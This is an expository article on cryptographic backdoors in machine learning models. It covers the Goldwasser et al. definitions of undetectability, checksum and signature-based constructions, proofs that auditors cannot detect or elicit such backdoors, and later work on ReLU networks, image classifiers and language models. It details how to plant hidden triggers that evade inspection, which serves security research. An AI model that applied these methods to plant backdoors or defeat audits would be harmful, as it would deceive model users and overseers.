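# Cryptographic backdoors that cannot be detected even with full access to a model's weights

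## What does it mean for a backdoor to be undetectable?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that the trainer plants so that the holder of a secret can change the model's output on chosen inputs. Security researchers have been building backdoors into neural networks since at least 2017. For most of that time, "undetectable" meant only that existing detectors had missed the backdoor, and new attacks kept getting past new detectors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines undetectability the way cryptographers define the security of a cipher. It proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, in some settings even when the tester reads every weight (the numbers that training adjusts).

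"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses the example of a bank that wants a classifier to approve or deny loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank lacks the staff and computers to train one, so it pays an outside provider, Snoogle. The bank tests the classifier on applications it had held back and finds it as accurate as promised. But Snoogle has built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, say in the lowest digits of the amount requested, turns a refusal into an approval. Finding the right change requires a secret that Snoogle keeps, so Snoogle can sell a "profile-cleaning" service to anyone the bank would turn down.

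The accuracy test was very unlikely to catch this backdoor, because a sample of ordinary applications almost certainly won't include one with exactly the right low-order digits. The bank could also feed the classifier strange inputs or hire an auditor to examine its weights. We need some definitions to ask precisely whether these or any other possible tests, including ones nobody has invented yet, could detect the backdoor.

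### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Goldwasser and colleagues set the problem up with three algorithms. Train is the honest one. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution $D$ and returns a classifier $h$, which assigns one of two labels, $+1$ or $-1$, to any input $x$ (a list of $d$ numbers). Backdoor is what a dishonest provider runs instead. It also draws examples from $D$ and returns a classifier, written $\tilde h$, but along with it comes a backdoor key, $bk$. Activate takes an ordinary input $x$ and the key, and returns an altered input $x'$ such that

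$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

For a classifier with only two labels, Activate changes an input by at most a fixed distance $\gamma$, and the classifier gives the changed input the opposite label. Snoogle would therefore run it only on applications the classifier would otherwise refuse. In a variant for models that output a number between $-1$ and $1$, the attacker picks an end of the scale, and the output must be within a small distance $\beta$ of it.

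The bank holds only $\tilde h$. Snoogle holds both $\tilde h$ and the key $bk$. It can share the key with friends, who can then run Activate on their own computers without access to the bank's systems. A customer who buys a cleaned profile gets one activated input but not the key.

The definition puts no limit on how Backdoor works. Snoogle may corrupt the training data, edit weights by hand or tamper with the random numbers that training uses. The only constraint is that the result must pass for something Train could have produced. If honest classifiers are accurate, backdoored ones must be too, since otherwise measuring accuracy would expose them, so activated inputs must be vanishingly rare in the natural data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that corrupting the training data, the most popular method in the experimental literature, would usually violate this constraint, because statistical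 methods for detecting its traces already exist.

### Advantage, and when it counts as zero

A distinguisher is a test that receives a model and outputs 1 (say, for "looks clean") or 0. The measure of a distinguisher $A$ is its advantage,

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\bigr|,$$

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training and of the test itself. A test that ignores the model has advantage 0 and a perfect one has advantage 1.

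Suppose an auditor's test passes 900 out of 1,000 honest models and 899 out of 1,000 backdoored ones. Its advantage is 0.001, because it flags 101 backdoored models but also 100 honest ones. The auditor could still truthfully advertise that the test clears 90% of honest models and has caught 101 backdoored ones. If a fair coin toss decides which kind of model she receives, and she guesses from the test result, she is right with probability $\tfrac12(0.900)+\tfrac12(0.101)=0.5005$. Boneh and Shoup (2017) explain in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* that the advantage is always twice the amount by which this probability exceeds one half.

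For a backdoor to be undetectable, any efficient algorithm's advantage in detecting it must be negligible. Cryptographers define both terms using a security parameter $n$. Increasing $n$ makes the system bigger and the attacker's job harder. An efficient algorithm is a randomised one whose running time grows at most polynomially in $n$. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial $p$, it falls below $1/p(n)$ once $n$ is large enough. So $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^{100}$ is not. The definition is this strict because repeated tests can amplify a small advantage. An auditor who could keep ordering fresh models from the same source would turn an advantage of 0.001 into near-certainty after a million or so orders. The same method works on $1/n^{100}$ with an absurdly large but still polynomial number of orders, whereas no polynomial number is enough for a negligible advantage.

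These definitions describe behaviour as $n$ grows, so they are of limited use for judging a particular network. For example, the function $2^{-n/1000}$ is negligible, yet it equals one half at $n=1000$. To apply a theorem to an actual model, someone has to fix $n$ and estimate how much computation the best known attack would take, as engineers do for ciphers. Boneh and Shoup warn that the formal terms match the intuitive ones only crudely. Their practical benchmark for a determined, well-funded adversary is 10,000 computers running for ten years.

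Some results in this literature also fall short of the cryptographic standard. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that for one of the two network types in the 2022 white-box results, the proof guarantees only that the advantage tends to zero. An advantage of $1/\log n$ also tends to zero, but an auditor with repeated access would easily detect the backdoor.

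### What the proofs rest on

Nobody can yet prove that a problem useful for cryptography has no efficient solution. Cryptographers therefore start from a hardness assumption, an unproved hypothesis that no efficient algorithm solves some well-studied problem. They then give a reduction, which converts any distinguisher with more than negligible advantage into an efficient algorithm for that problem. If the assumption is true, no such distinguisher exists.

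The weakest assumption in general use is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on a typical output; multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Cryptographers can build digital signature schemes and pseudorandom generators from any one-way function. In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a secret signing key attaches a short string to a message, and anyone can check that string with a public verification key. Nobody else can forge a valid string for a new message, even after seeing valid ones for many messages of their own choosing. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one.

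The generator illustrates what a hidden backdoor in the weights might look like. The seed determines every digit of its output, so the output is far from random, but nobody without the seed can feasibly find the pattern. The white-box constructions of 2022 also rely on patterns that are present but infeasible to find. They depend on more specific assumptions, either that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, or that a densely connected cluster planted in a random graph is hard to find.

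### What the auditor may look at

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish three strengths of undetectability according to what the distinguisher receives. Under statistic-access undetectability, it receives only averages over the data, such as the expected error, and these must agree to within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ for clean and backdoored models. The bank's accuracy check is a test of this kind. Under black-box undetectability, the distinguisher can query the model on any inputs and choose each query based on earlier answers. Under white-box undetectability, it receives the complete description of the model, including its connections and weights. An auditor who has the weights can run the model, and one who can run the model on data can estimate averages, so white-box undetectability is the hardest for an attacker to achieve and the most alarming if achieved.

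Here, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the auditor's access to the model. In research on attacks, they usually describe what the attacker knows, but the attacker here trained the model and always knows everything about it.

Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes two reasons for outsourcing training, which correspond to the two levels of undetectability. A company with no machine learning staff hands over its data, specifies nothing about the network and tests the result by trying it out. A black-box undetectable backdoor would pass those tests. Another company knows exactly which architecture and training procedure it wants but lacks the hardware. It can inspect the finished weights against its specification, so only a white-box undetectable backdoor would escape detection.

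The two levels differ greatly. The black-box construction of 2022 adds a signature checker to an arbitrary model. In the plainest version, an auditor who opens the file may spot the checker at once. Michael Kim, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that it might just be a piece of Python code that does something different when the "evil mechanism" fires. The white-box construction tampers with the random numbers in a network's first layer and leaves nothing so obvious, but it covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger notion, statistical undetectability, which puts no limit on the auditor's computing time.

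### Undetectable compared with what?

All of these definitions compare the distribution of models that Train returns with the distribution that Backdoor returns, so they don't make sense for a single model. The distribution from Train is the clean distribution, and a claim of undetectability is incomplete until someone specifies it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) adopts the 2022 definition and keeps this explicit by calling a backdoor undetectable "with respect to the training procedure Train".

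Whether a backdoor counts as undetectable depends on which honest training procedure the backdoored models are compared with. Suppose the honest procedure attaches a signature checker to every model and then destroys the signing key. A provider who follows the same procedure but keeps the key produces exactly the same distribution of models, so no distinguisher has any advantage, whatever its computing power. This one-line proof of undetectability is worthless, because nobody trains models that way and an auditor who found a signature checker in a loan classifier would question why it was there.

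Goldwasser and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon. That work showed how to produce a model that is right on its training data and wrong nearly everywhere else, yet indistinguishable from one that generalises well. The model is an obfuscated program, meaning code rewritten so that nobody can follow it. Ordinary training does not produce such programs, so someone inspecting the model could tell that it was not trained in the ordinary way.

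The white-box results of 2022 do well by this standard. Their main clean distribution is the output of Random Fourier Features, a learning algorithm published fifteen years before the paper. The algorithm draws the first layer of weights from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and never changes them, so the distribution of an honest first layer is known exactly. A client who ordered this algorithm by name would have no efficient way to tell that the provider had inserted a backdoor. But few clients would order it, because today's deep networks adjust all their weights during training.

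A network downloaded from a public repository is a single file from one training run, and nobody can write down the distribution it came from, so there is no known clean distribution to compare it with. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) construct one by adding a measured amount of random noise to the published weights. They count the noisy copies as clean because every copy gives the same labels as the original, provided the original classifier decides its cases by a sufficient margin. They argue that a sound detector should not reject a classifier that does its job and contains no planted trigger. Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy copies are no longer a naturally occurring distribution of weights.

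The objection seems right, and it limits the result without refuting it. The proof covers an auditor who tries to distinguish backdoored models from clean models with added noise. It leaves open whether she could distinguish both from weights that came straight out of training. Choudhary and colleagues can fairly reply that rejecting every model with added noise would mean rejecting harmless ones. But a repository's operators might be willing to do that if honest uploaders have little reason to add noise.

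### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An activated input looks much like an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model misclassify it. Nearly all classifiers have adversarial examples that nobody planted, so a sceptic might wonder what a backdoor adds to a model that is already so easy to fool.

Part of the answer is exclusivity. Anyone who searches well enough can exploit a natural weakness, while a backdoor serves those who hold the key. The size of the change differs too. Geometry in $d$ dimensions more or less guarantees that a typical input lies within about $\sqrt d$ of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier, whereas the 2022 backdoors need a change of only about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for a small $\varepsilon$ of the attacker's choosing. With a million input coordinates and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and leaving constants aside, that is 4 against 1,000.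 (The larger figure is what geometry makes unavoidable. A particular network may well have adversarial examples much closer by.)

Better training will not solve the problem either. Suppose a training procedure produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and a provider has an undetectable backdoor with respect to that procedure. Then there are classifiers in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish them from the robust ones. An efficient certifier that reliably passed robust models and failed fragile ones would be such a test, so none can exist. For certifiers that only query the model, this holds for every training procedure, given one-way functions. For certifiers that read the weights, it holds only where someone has built a white-box undetectable backdoor, which in 2022 meant the one-hidden-layer networks.

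Checking that the provider ran the agreed training program on the agreed data is also not enough to rule out a backdoor. In the white-box constructions, the provider does exactly that and tampers only with the program's random numbers.

### Learning from activated inputs

Suppose a hundred customers buy cleaned profiles from Snoogle and compare them. If they can work out how to clean another profile on their own, Snoogle no longer controls who can use its backdoor, and the bank faces many more attackers. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if this cannot happen, and they treat this property as separate from undetectability.

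The definition of non-replicability compares a customer with an outsider. Both have the model, but only the customer can submit inputs to Activate. She can submit as many as an efficient algorithm has time for, choosing each one after seeing the earlier results. Both try to produce a pair of nearby inputs that the model labels differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient customer, there is an efficient outsider who does as well, up to a negligible difference. The activated input in the customer's pair must not be one she got from Activate. Otherwise she could succeed by pairing one of those with an ordinary input near the original, without finding a new activated input herself.

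The definition compares the customer with an outsider because of natural adversarial examples. If it simply required that the customer be unable to find any new adversarial pair, most models would fail it even before anyone planted a backdoor. Non-replicability guarantees that seeing activated inputs doesn't help her find one. If the honest training procedure leaves no adversarial examples of its own, nobody without the key can find a new pair, however many they have seen.

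A backdoor can be non-replicable without being white-box undetectable, and vice versa. The white-box undetectable constructions of 2022 are replicable because Activate adds the same vector, which is the key, to every input. A customer can recover the key by subtracting her original application from the cleaned one, and can then offer the same service to others. The signature-based backdoor is non-replicable, but anyone who reads the weights may be able to detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure admits a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

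## How can a backdoor be made impossible to trigger without a key?

Snoogle needs a test that ordinary applications almost never pass, but that it can make any application pass by changing a few details. It can then build a classifier that gives Snoogle's chosen decision when an application passes the test, and otherwise gives the same decision as an honestly trained classifier. Whether anyone else can use the backdoor depends on the test. Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple checksum, which anyone who reads the weights can learn to satisfy, then replace it with a digital signature, which nobody can feasibly produce without the signing key.

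### A backdoor built from a checksum

The checksum looks only at the signs of the input's $d$ coordinates. The trainer splits the coordinates into $n$ groups of roughly equal size, $I_1,\dots,I_n$, and picks $n$ secret random bits, $v_1,\dots,v_n$. A group has parity 1 if an odd number of its coordinates are zero or positive, and parity 0 otherwise. An input passes if every group's parity equals the group's secret bit:

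$$\bigoplus_{j\in I_i}\operatorname{sgn}(x_j)=v_i\quad\text{for every } i=1,\dots,n.$$

Here $\operatorname{sgn}$ is 1 for a coordinate that is zero or positive and 0 for a negative one, and $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2.

The trainer also picks one coordinate, $x_{out}$, to encode the desired output. The backdoored network runs the original network and the checksum side by side. A selector at the end outputs the sign of $x_{out}$ if the checksum passes and the original network's output if it fails.

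A toy case has 12 coordinates in four groups of three. The secret bits are 0, 0, 1, 0, and $x_{out}$ is $x_1$. The classifier refuses the application below, and Snoogle wants it approved, so $x_1$ must become positive.

| Group | Signs before | Parity before | Secret bit | Signs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | − + + | 0 | 0 | + − + |
| $x_4,x_5,x_6$ | + − − | 1 | 0 | − − − |
| $x_7,x_8,x_9$ | − − − | 0 | 1 | + − − |
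| $x_{10},x_{11},x_{12}$ | + + + | 1 | 0 | − + + |

The last three groups have the wrong parity, and flipping one sign in each corrects them. The top group already has the right parity, but $x_1$ is negative. Flipping $x_1$ changes the parity, so Snoogle flips $x_2$ as well. The total of five flips is the worst case, with one for each of the four groups and one for the chosen answer. In general, $n+1$ flips suffice, and no coordinate changes in absolute value.

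An application passes by accident if its parities already match the secret. The one in the table started with parities 0, 1, 0, 1, which match only one of the 16 possible secrets, so a randomly chosen secret makes it pass with probability 1/16. With $n$ groups the probability is $2^{-n}$. Goldwasser and colleagues have in mind an $n$ of about 2048, with many more coordinates than that. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so at most 2,049 flips would change under 1.4% of them.

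The $2^{-n}$ is the probability, over the choice of secret, that one fixed input passes, not the fraction of real applicants who pass. If every coordinate were a nonnegative quantity like age or income, all applicants would have the same signs and therefore the same parities, so either all would pass or none would. The probability that all pass is still $2^{-n}$, so accidental triggering is still not a concern. But using the backdoor could require entering a negative income, which would look odd on a loan application, so for such data the trainer would do better to take parities of the lowest digits.

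An auditor who can only query the model won't find this backdoor. The model answers exactly as the original network would until one of her queries passes the checksum. With $q$ queries, her chance of ever passing it is at most $q/2^n$, so for $n=2048$, a trillion queries (about $2^{40}$) give her a chance of at most about $2^{-2008}$. This bound holds however much computing time she has, so the checksum is black-box undetectable without any cryptographic assumption. Snoogle needs the signature to protect the backdoor from people with more than query access, namely auditors who hold the weights and customers who hold activated inputs.

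The checksum fails against an auditor who has the weights. It can easily be built into a neural network from perceptrons, which are units that output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two input bits, weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2, a perceptron computes AND. Other settings give OR and NOT, and together these gates can compute anything a logical circuit can. The backdoored model is therefore a neural network throughout, but part of it computes parities and feeds a selector, a structure that training would not produce. An auditor who finds that part can also read off the groups and the secret bits, and can then activate any input.

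Customers can learn the secret too. The parities of an activated input are the secret bits, so a customer who knows the groups can compute the secret from one cleaned profile. If she doesn't know the groups, she can collect many cleaned profiles, whose signs all satisfy the same $n$ linear equations modulo 2. She can recover these equations with standard linear algebra once she has enough varied profiles.

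*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* describes an even simpler design with the same two faults. The model checks the lowest-order bits of the input for a fixed password, followed by the desired answer. The password appears in the model's description, so anyone who can read the model can use it.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

The checksum uses the same secret bits to check an input and to make one that passes. The model must contain those bits to do the check, so anyone who can read the model can activate the backdoor. A digital signature scheme uses a different key for each task. The model contains only the verification key, and Snoogle keeps the signing key needed to make a valid signature.

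Suppose the input is a string of bits, and split it into three parts, $x=(w,y,\sigma)$. The part $\sigma$ has $n$ bits, enough to hold a signature. The part $y$ is a single bit for the desired answer, and $w$ is everything else. Backdoor takes a finished model $h$, generates a signing key $sk$ and a verification key $vk$, and returns

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y) \text{ under } vk,\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

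The backdoor key is $sk$. To activate the backdoor on an input, Snoogle sets $y$ to 0 for an approval or 1 for a refusal, signs $(w,y)$, and overwrites $\sigma$ with the signature. This changes at most $n+1$ bits, so the input moves a Euclidean distance of at most $\sqrt{n+1}$. For the change to go unnoticed, $y$ and $\sigma$ should occupy inconspicuous bits, such as the least significant digits of the numbers on the form.

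The signature depends on the part $w$, which does not change. If a customer copies the signature from her cleaned profile into her brother's application, the check fails because Snoogle signed a different message.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, then every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. One-way functions are enough to build such schemes. The backdooring procedure uses no training data and does not change $h$, so a trainer can add the mechanism to any classifier after training.

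Ordinary unforgeability only prevents an attacker from producing valid signatures on new messages. Strong unforgeability also prevents an attacker from producing a second valid signature on a message that was already signed. Without it, a customer might alter the signature in her own profile into another valid one, creating a new activated input without the key.

### Why queries do not reveal the backdoor

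The proof of black-box undetectability turns any successful distinguisher into a signature forger. Suppose a distinguisher that can only query the model has advantage $\epsilon$, and suppose it is run twice with the same random choices, once on an honest model $h$ and once on the backdoored model $\tilde h$ made from $h$. The two models agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so the runs are identical until the distinguisher submits an input that contains one. If it never does, it gives the same output both times. It must therefore submit a valid signature with probability at least $\epsilon$.

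A forger can exploit this with only the verification key. It trains a model $h$ honestly, attaches a signature check that uses the key, and lets the distinguisher query the result. Because verification is public, the forger can test each query and output the first one that passes. It succeeds with probability at least $\epsilon$, and it runs in polynomial time if training and the distinguisher do. If the signature scheme is unforgeable, such a forger has only a negligible chance of success, so $\epsilon$ is negligible.

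### Why buying activated inputs does not help

To prove that the backdoor is non-replicable, Goldwasser and colleagues show how an outsider who has only the model can do as well as any given customer.

Suppose the customer, after her purchases, produces a new pair of nearby inputs that the model labels differently. The activated input in the pair can't contain a valid signature, except with negligible probability, because she would have had to forge it. The difference in labels therefore comes from the underlying classifier $h$, not the backdoor, which makes the inputs a natural adversarial pair.

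The outsider can find this pair without buying anything, by running the customer's method on an altered copy of the model. The method needs activated inputs, which he can't make without Snoogle's signing key. So he generates his own signing and verification keys, replaces Snoogle's verification key in his copy with his own, and signs whatever inputs the method needs. The method works just as well on this copy because his keys come from the same distribution as Snoogle's. It produces an adversarial pair for $h$, and since $h$ is the same in both models, the pair also works on Snoogle's model.

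The formal definition has a small gap when the model is a two-label classifier. It forbids the customer from reusing a purchased input as the activated member of her pair, but not as the ordinary member. The other conditions treat the two members alike, so she could win by submitting a purchased pair in reverse order. Forbidding purchased inputs in both positions closes the gap. The proof requires this stricter rule anyway, because it assumes that neither member contains a signature from Snoogle.

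The guarantee only prevents people from making new activated inputs without the key. A customer can still give her own cleaned profile to someone else to submit.

### Unelicitable is not the same as undetectable

The forger's argument still works if the distinguisher can read the weights as well as query the model. The forger trained $h$ itself and knows the verification key, so it can provide the complete weights of both $h$ and $\tilde h$. The two models still differ only on inputs with valid signatures, and any efficient search that found such an input would have forged a signature. So no efficient search finds one, even with access to the weights, and the backdoor is unelicitable. This holds for searches that follow gradients through the network, searches guided by a full understanding of every unit, and methods not yet invented.

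However, the verification circuit and its verification key are visible in the weights. If honest training never produces such a circuit, a test that looks for one can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones with an advantage close to 1. The signature backdoor is therefore detectable with white-box access, even though it is unelicitable.

Undetectable backdoors are easy to confuse with backdoors that are impossible to trigger without a key, because the difference disappears for an auditor who can only query the model. She sees only outputs, so she can't detect the backdoor without finding an input that triggers it, but an auditor with the weights can detect a backdoor without being able to trigger it.

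She can even work out what the lock protects by replacing the verification key in her own copy of the model with one she has generated, as the outsider did in the proof. She can then sign applications herself and watch the copy approve them all. But she can't produce a single application that the bank's actual model wrongly approves, so if the bank will act only on a demonstrated failure, she has none to offer. The later discussion of audits considers what an auditor should conclude from a circuit she can see but can't trigger.

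There is much less room for the reverse, a backdoor that is white-box undetectable but easy to elicit. An efficient search that found adversarial pairs noticeably more often in backdoored models than in clean ones could be used to tell them apart, so white-box undetectability rules out such a search. It doesn't rule out a search that succeeds equally often on both kinds of model, which might exist if the honest classifiers are all easy to fool.

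Goldwasser and colleagues credit the earlier idea of inputs that exist but that nobody can find to Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who used signatures to defend classifiers in 2020. In their setting, ordinary inputs come with signatures, which the classifier checks. Adversarial examples still exist, but finding one takes more computation than any efficient attacker has. The backdoor also relies on signatures being easy to check and hard to forge, but uses them to attack the classifier.

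### How much the circuit stands out

A network of perceptrons can check a signature because the check is an ordinary computation. A direct implementation might need many more layers than the classifier it runs alongside. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the depth by lengthening the signature to include a complete record of the computation that verifies the original signature. The network then only has to check that each step in the record follows from the steps before. It can do all these checks in parallel and combine the results with one large AND. The checking circuit therefore has constant depth $c$, and adding it to a network of depth $d$ gives a network of depth $\max(c,d)$. The drawback is that the longer signature overwrites more of the input.

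One signature scheme based on lattices, by Cash, Hofheinz, Kiltz and Peikert, brings the circuit down to four layers. The message $m$ and the signature $\sigma$ are strings of bits, and verification consists of checking equations of the form

$$m\cdot A_i\cdot\sigma = y_i \pmod q,$$

where the matrices $A_i$ and the numbers $y_i$ belong to the verification key. The opening layer multiplies each bit of $m$ by each bit of $\sigma$. The next layer forms the weighted sums, subtracts the $y_i$, and applies the function $\sin(\pi z/q)$ to each result $z$. This function is zero exactly when $z$ is a multiple of $q$, so it does the modular arithmetic without any further machinery. Another layer checks that every value is close to zero, and the last one takes the AND.

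"Close to zero" means the network also accepts signatures that only nearly satisfy the equations. In many schemes this would make forgery easier, but in this one even an approximate solution is infeasible to find if the lattice problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

A network with a few layers of weighted sums and sines at least resembles something that training might produce. Goldwasser and colleagues think it would look more natural than an arbitrary verification circuit, but they couldn't prove this, and they don't claim that the backdoor is white-box undetectable. Later work hides the check by obfuscating the whole network, and compares the result with clean networks that are also obfuscated.

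### When inputs are not bits

The definition of $\tilde h$ assumes binary inputs, but most neural networks take real numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest reading one bit from each coordinate, such as its sign. This is sound if the network computes the sign exactly, because every input is then converted to bits before verification begins, and anyone who passes the check without the key has forged an ordinary signature. A perceptron can compute the sign exactly because its output jumps from 0 to 1.

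Today's networks mostly use a different unit, the ReLU, which outputs $\max(z,0)$. The output of a network made of ReLUs and weighted sums has no jumps, so some real-valued inputs will always produce values between those the circuit treats as 0 and 1. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk on joint work with three colleagues, the cryptographer Adi Shamir says the 2022 paper is technically correct but misses the interesting part of the problem by allowing only zeros and ones. He points out that a signature scheme that is secure on bits need not remain secure when a ReLU network verifies the signatures and an attacker can submit "bits" like 0.3 or −7.

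He illustrates the danger with a small password detector. The function

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+x_3-1)$$

is 1 on the bit string 101 and 0 on the other seven strings of three bits. Someone who can query it only with bits has to guess, and for a password of $n$ bits this takes on the order of $2^n$ tries. Someone who can query it with real numbers can start from $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$ and raise one coordinate at a time by 3. The three outputs are 2.5, 0 and 2.5. A positive output means that the bit is 1, and a zero means that it is 0, so three queries reveal the password. In general $n$ queries are enough. If a trainer implemented a password backdoor this way and the detector's value leaked into the model's output, even an auditor without the weights could extract the password.

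In the paper that followed the talk, which has the same title, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) showed that the problem affects real ciphers. They built the encryption standard AES from ReLUs in the natural way, so that it gave the right output on every string of bits, and then recovered the secret key using inputs that were not bits. The attack on the full AES-128 cipher succeeded every time.

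A signature verifier contains no secret to steal, but an attacker could still defeat it by finding any list of real numbers that makes it output "valid", whether or not the numbers correspond to a genuine signature. Someone with the weights could then activate the backdoor without the key. The proof that no efficient search succeeds wouldn't rule this out, because it covers only signatures made of bits.

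Shamir and his colleagues also propose a repair. Extra units push every input value below 0.33 to 0 and every value above 0.66 to 1. If any value lies between these thresholds, another part of the network forces the output to 0. Any input that still passes rounds to a valid signature made of bits, so finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature. The repair adds a constant number of layers, and the number of extra units grows in proportion to the number of inputs and outputs.

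That proof assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an input value that the repaired AES network fails to turn into a bit, and used it to recover the first round key, which for AES-128 is the whole key, with 128 queries. Such values exist in all four number formats they tried, from 16-bit to 64-bit, so more precision doesn't help. Adding a step that forces inputs into the range from 0 to 1 blocks their attack, but they leave open whether the construction can be proven secure in finite precision. They attacked a cipher with a secret key and did not forge signatures, but their result is a reason to be careful with the claim that a signature backdoor is unelicitable. That claim is proven for models that read exact bits, but for a ReLU network running on real hardware it depends on implementation details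 that the 2022 theorem doesn't cover.

### Signature backdoors in practice

Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues later applied cryptographic backdoors to language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built signature backdoors for image classifiers and measured how well they worked.

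One design avoids the trouble with real numbers by keeping the cryptography out of the network. It combines an ordinary image classifier with a separate verification program. The attacker hides a short message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of certain pixels, where the change is invisible to the eye. The program reads those bits and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the program swaps the score of the classifier's top choice with the score of a wrong class.

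The length of a signature limits which images can hold it. The experiments used Ed25519, a common scheme with 512-bit signatures, and Dilithium2, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and has signatures of about 19,000 bits. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and only 3,072 colour values, so a Dilithium2 signature doesn't fit when each value carries one bit. Signatures from both schemes fit into the larger ImageNet pictures, which were scaled to 224 by 224 pixels.

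With ResNet-18, a standard network, the classifier got 92.26% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images right, but only 0.80% of images carrying valid signatures. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03% with either scheme. When the message and signature were in the wrong place, the backdoor did not trigger, and accuracy was 92.29% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet. An error of a single pixel was enough to stop it from triggering. This precision keeps outsiders from triggering the backdoor, but it also means that the attacker must be able to submit raw image files that nothing resizes or compresses on the way.

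The image attack, as Ngo and colleagues describe it, is weaker than the 2022 construction in one respect, because its signatures can be reused. Goldwasser and colleagues sign all the rest of the input, so a signature works for one input only. Ngo and colleagues sign a text of the attacker's choosing plus the image's correct label, and the verification program doesn't check that either belongs to the image. A customer with one activated image could copy the hidden bits into the same pixels of another image, and the signature would still be valid. Ngo and colleagues restate the theorem on non-replicability, but it doesn't apply to a program that works this way. Signing a digest of the remaining pixels, and having the program check it, would tie each signature to its image.

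The backdoor also slows the classifier. Extracting a Dilithium2 signature from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18 on it. The relative delay is smaller with larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect that parallel processing would reduce it further. But the program has to attempt the extraction on every image, since any of them might carry a signature, and a bank that timed its classifier might notice the delay. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the model's answers, so the theorem doesn't rule out detection by timing.

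Ngo and colleagues also used the mechanism for protection, including as a watermark that lets an owner prove a model is theirs. They took 100 pictures of handwritten digits and gave each a label computed from the picture and a secret key. With valid signatures, both models they tested reproduced all of these labels. Without them, the CIFAR-10 model reproduced 14% and the ImageNet model reproduced none. An independent auditor who holds the signatures could query a suspected copy to settle who owns it.

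Another use is access control. A user who supplies the right key gets the classifier's normal answers. Without the key, accuracy is 9.91% on CIFAR-10 or 0.09% on ImageNet, about the same as guessing. In this design the user submits the signing key itself along with the images, which is odd because signature schemes are normally meant to let the signer keep the key secret.

They also simulated 100 customers, each with a separate copy of the model and a separate set of labels for the same 100 pictures. Each copy matched all of its own customer's labels. On CIFAR-10, it matched other customers' labels 10.04% of the time on average and never more than 23%. On ImageNet, the average was 0.10% and the maximum was 2%. If a copy leaked, the model's owner could use these labels to tell which customer's copy it was.

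These protections hold only while the other party is limited to queries. Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, including further training, but the proof assumes that the verification program stays in place. Someone who steals the files can see the program, as an auditor could, and disconnect it. A thief with only query access could also train an imitation on the model's answers, which would carry no watermark. Ngo and colleagues suggest limiting queries or requiring authentication to prevent this, and leave protection against people who can read the model to future work.

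## How can a backdoor be hidden from someone who reads the weights?

The signature checker stands out because honest training never produces one. To escape detection, a backdoor has to be placed where honest weights are already random, so that its secret pattern looks like noise. Goldwasser and colleagues hid one in random Fourier features, a learning method whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Their dishonest trainer draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution with a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the classifier's decisions. Detecting the pattern from the weights is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently.

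### Random Fourier features

A kernel classifier labels a new input by measuring how similar it is to each training example, which becomes slow when there are many examples. In 2007, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed that a layer of random cosines can stand in for the similarity measure, leaving only an ordinary linear classifier to train. The result is a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

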